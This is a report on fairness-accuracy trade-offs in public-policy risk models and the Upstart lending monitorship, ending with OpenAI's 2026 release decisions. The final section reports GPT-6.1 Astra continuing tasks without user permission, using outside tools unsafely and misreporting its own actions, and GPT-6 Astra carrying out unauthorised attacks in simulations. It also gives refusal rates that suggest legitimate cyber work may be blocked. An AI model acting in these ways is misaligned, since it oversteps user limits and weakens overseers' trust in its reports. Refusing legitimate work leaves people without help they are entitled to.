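*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examines four cases in which a programme can't help everyone who needs it. A model ranks the candidates, and the programme helps those at the top. Three of the cases came from work with government agencies. Every four months, Johnson County in Kansas could offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose in California could not inspect all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties each year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students most likely to drop out of about 300,000 in total. The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding charity for schools, and involved a hypothetical service that could advise 1,000 fundraising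 projects in two months.

The primary objective was precision, the share of people on the list who turn out to need help. The fairness requirement was equal opportunity, measured by recall, the share of people in need who are on the list. The groups differed by race in Kansas, neighbourhood income in San Jose, whether students were too old for their grade in El Salvador, and school poverty in the fundraising data.

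Rodolfa and colleagues trained many standard models for each case. They then gave each group its own score threshold, which equalised recall without making the list longer. They set the thresholds on data from one period and tested them on data from a later one, as an agency would have to.

Without the adjustment, recall was 50% higher for white people in the Kansas data, and the gap reached 250% for the students in El Salvador. The adjustment removed most of the disparity in all four cases and never changed average precision by more than one percentage point. In Kansas, one point is five people on a list of 500. The tests compared only a few time periods, so they can't rule out a small loss of precision, but a large one is unlikely.

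A hypothetical example shows how the loss can be so small. Suppose two groups each contain 1,200 people in need, and a programme's list of 500 people includes 180 of those in need from the first group and 120 from the second. The programme then replaces 60 people from the first group with 60 from the second, all near the cut-off, where about half the people in each group need help. If 51% of those it removes and 49% of those it adds need help, the list now reaches about 149 people in need in each group, and precision falls from 60% to 59.8%. The loss is small because the programme swaps only borderline cases, as with the employer's thresholds earlier.

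Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss may stay small when the list is short, because people in need are then common near the cut-off and a few swaps are enough. They suggest the same may be true when the model predicts about equally well for every group. Both ideas are conjectures, and the evidence for the first is thin, since precision in Kansas hardly changed at any list length they tried.

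In the first experiment on the Kansas data, every unadjusted model tried had a significant disparity, so picking a fairer model from the set would not have been enough. This result doesn't fit the common alternative explanation that many models are almost equally accurate and some happen to be fair.

In their later experiments on census data, described earlier, Cruz and Hardt also found group thresholds hard to beat. This supports the method, but doesn't show that the loss is generally negligible. Although a field trial in San Jose confirmed that the model predicted violations well, Rodolfa and colleagues tested the fairness adjustments in all four cases only on past data.

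### A lender's search for a fairer model

American lenders generally can't use separate thresholds for different groups, because the law forbids them to use race or sex as an input to a credit model. A lender who wants to reduce a disparity has to look for a different model. Laufer and Raghavan explain that there are often many equally accurate ways to select people, some of which disadvantage a group more than others do. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that a less discriminatory model exists in nearly all cases of disparate impact and that firms have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find one.

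Lenders rarely publish such searches. Upstart, whose model assesses and prices consumer loans for banks and investors, is an exception. In 2020, two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, objected to Upstart's use of data about applicants' education. The three parties appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the monitor's search for a fairer model. The monitor looked for alternatives if the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, as it was under Upstart's model. It trained many models with different input variables and settings, and judged them by Upstart's own error score, in which lower is better. Most were too inaccurate or no fairer than Upstart's model. The table compares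 Upstart's model with the two alternatives that the monitor examined most closely.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Annual rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Both models raised the approval ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 90%. The exact ratios are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much error each step towards equal approval added.

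The table also shows that the loss depends on whose performance one measures. Upstart earns a fee on each loan an applicant accepts, so either model would have raised its direct income. The banks and investors who fund the loans would have made less profit, and Upstart might later have lost their business.

The profit figures probably overstate the loss. They are calculated as if the current model's forecasts were correct, so every disagreement counts as a mistake by the alternative. In a check on past loans, the current model and both alternatives predicted too many defaults. Nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the figures also leave out good borrowers whom the current model rejects.

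In a separate test, the monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. A difference that looks clear during development may therefore matter little once the economy and the applicants change. The test was not fully independent, however, because the monitor had used data that included the 2019 loans when deciding which variables to drop.

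### How much loss is acceptable, and who decides?

The monitor would accept an alternative if its average error was within one standard error of the current model's average, a range of 10 points. Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed. Upstart instead tests whether one model is reliably worse than another on the same test data.

These rules can give different results. In an example made up for this report, the current model's error is 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 on five test sets, and the alternative's is 5 points higher on each. The current model's average of 100 has a standard error of about 7, so the alternative, with an average of 105, passes the monitor's test. Upstart's test would reject it because it was worse on all five sets.

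Upstart's comparison is better at detecting a difference, but a real difference can still be too small to matter to the business, which is the monitor's main argument. The monitor's range isn't a good measure of business importance either. It narrows as a lender gathers more test data, so the same alternative could be acceptable for a small lender and unacceptable for a large one (own reasoning). With the 15 test results that Upstart normally uses, instead of five, the monitor estimated a range of about 5 points, and Model 2 only just fell within it.

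A lender's other decisions about its models may be a better guide to how much accuracy it can give up. Some lenders rebuild a model only when its accuracy on later data has fallen by more than 5%, and accept the same loss for a fairer model. Upstart typically updates a model only if its error score improves by at least one point, which suggests that it can tolerate smaller differences. Upstart replied that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible, because its investors are highly sensitive to errors about risk.

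Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, records that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations but rejected this one, and the parties never agreed on it. Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished testing Model 2, so there are no results from real use of the alternative. The company said that its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

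Relman Colfax also writes that a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is common in its experience, because developers have tuned the current model for the same measure they use to judge the alternative. It warns that lenders will rarely if ever adopt an alternative if it has to match the current model's score exactly.

Differences between the two settings could explain why this experience seems to conflict with the results of Rodolfa and colleagues. The public programmes could use group membership and had to equalise recall. A lender can't use group membership, and the monitor compared approval rates, which can differ even under perfect prediction, as in the earlier hiring example (own reasoning).

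Courts and regulators had set no numerical limit on the acceptable loss of accuracy, and the legal duty itself is now in dispute. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to state that the act doesn't cover disparate impact. The change took effect on 21 July and reversed a position that dated from 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. While the change stands, the act gives lenders no reason to accept any loss of accuracy to reduce a disparity.

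Opponents have filed at least two lawsuits. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* reports that the plaintiffs in the first include BLDS, a statistics company that worked on the Upstart monitorship. Written arguments in that case run until January 2027, and Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reported in November that the amended regulation was still in force. States can set their own rules, but these face challenges too. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association has asked a federal court to strike down the rule, which it says pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

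Without a legal duty, fewer lenders may search, and even fewer may publish what they find. Relman Colfax suspected that many companies would not have shared the kind of information Upstart did. Without that information, a claimant would have to estimate the frontier from outside the company, for example with Cen and colleagues' formula, described earlier.

### Two release decisions at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI restricted one new model and held back another for safety reasons. In both cases, people compared the model with a standard and decided what to release. These decisions are not constrained training, and the public accounts don't measure how much performance users went without.

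The first model was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this meant that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

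Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version of GPT-6 Astra reviews code for security flaws and fixes them, but refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit. A security researcher who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious therefore could not get one from the public version (own example). According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the most advanced cyber features, and warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse. OpenAI's warning gives no estimate of how often such mistakes occur.

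The closest comparison between a restricted model and an unrestricted counterpart comes from OpenAI's previous generation. In tests reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work. A version without the system-level guardrails answered 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model for approved defenders, answered 95%. Removing the system-level guardrails made almost no difference, so most of the refusals probably come from the model's training (own reasoning).

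These figures measure how much the models refuse, not how much useful work is lost. They don't separate legitimate requests from dangerous ones, and the two models may also differ in skill. The safety tax in the previous section doesn't measure this loss either, because it concerns general abilities such as mathematics, while the limit on Astra deliberately withholds a particular ability.

The second model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due for release in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved it after internal tests. The model sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe, and it was less reliable than its predecessor at reporting what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had also improved in that it was less likely to stop before finishing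 a difficult task.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off in remarks quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). An agent that pushes through obstacles finishes more tasks, but some of those obstacles are limits its user set. The conflict is plausible, but one model isn't enough evidence that it is unavoidable. OpenAI is investigating the cause of the regression, which suggests the company thinks a model could be both persistent and obedient.

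The decision resembles a result of No Solution Found, with GPT-6 Astra as the fallback. But the public accounts give no numerical limit or level of confidence, only Jain's judgement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. An outsider would need results from the same tests on both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra to judge whether OpenAI applied the same standard to each.
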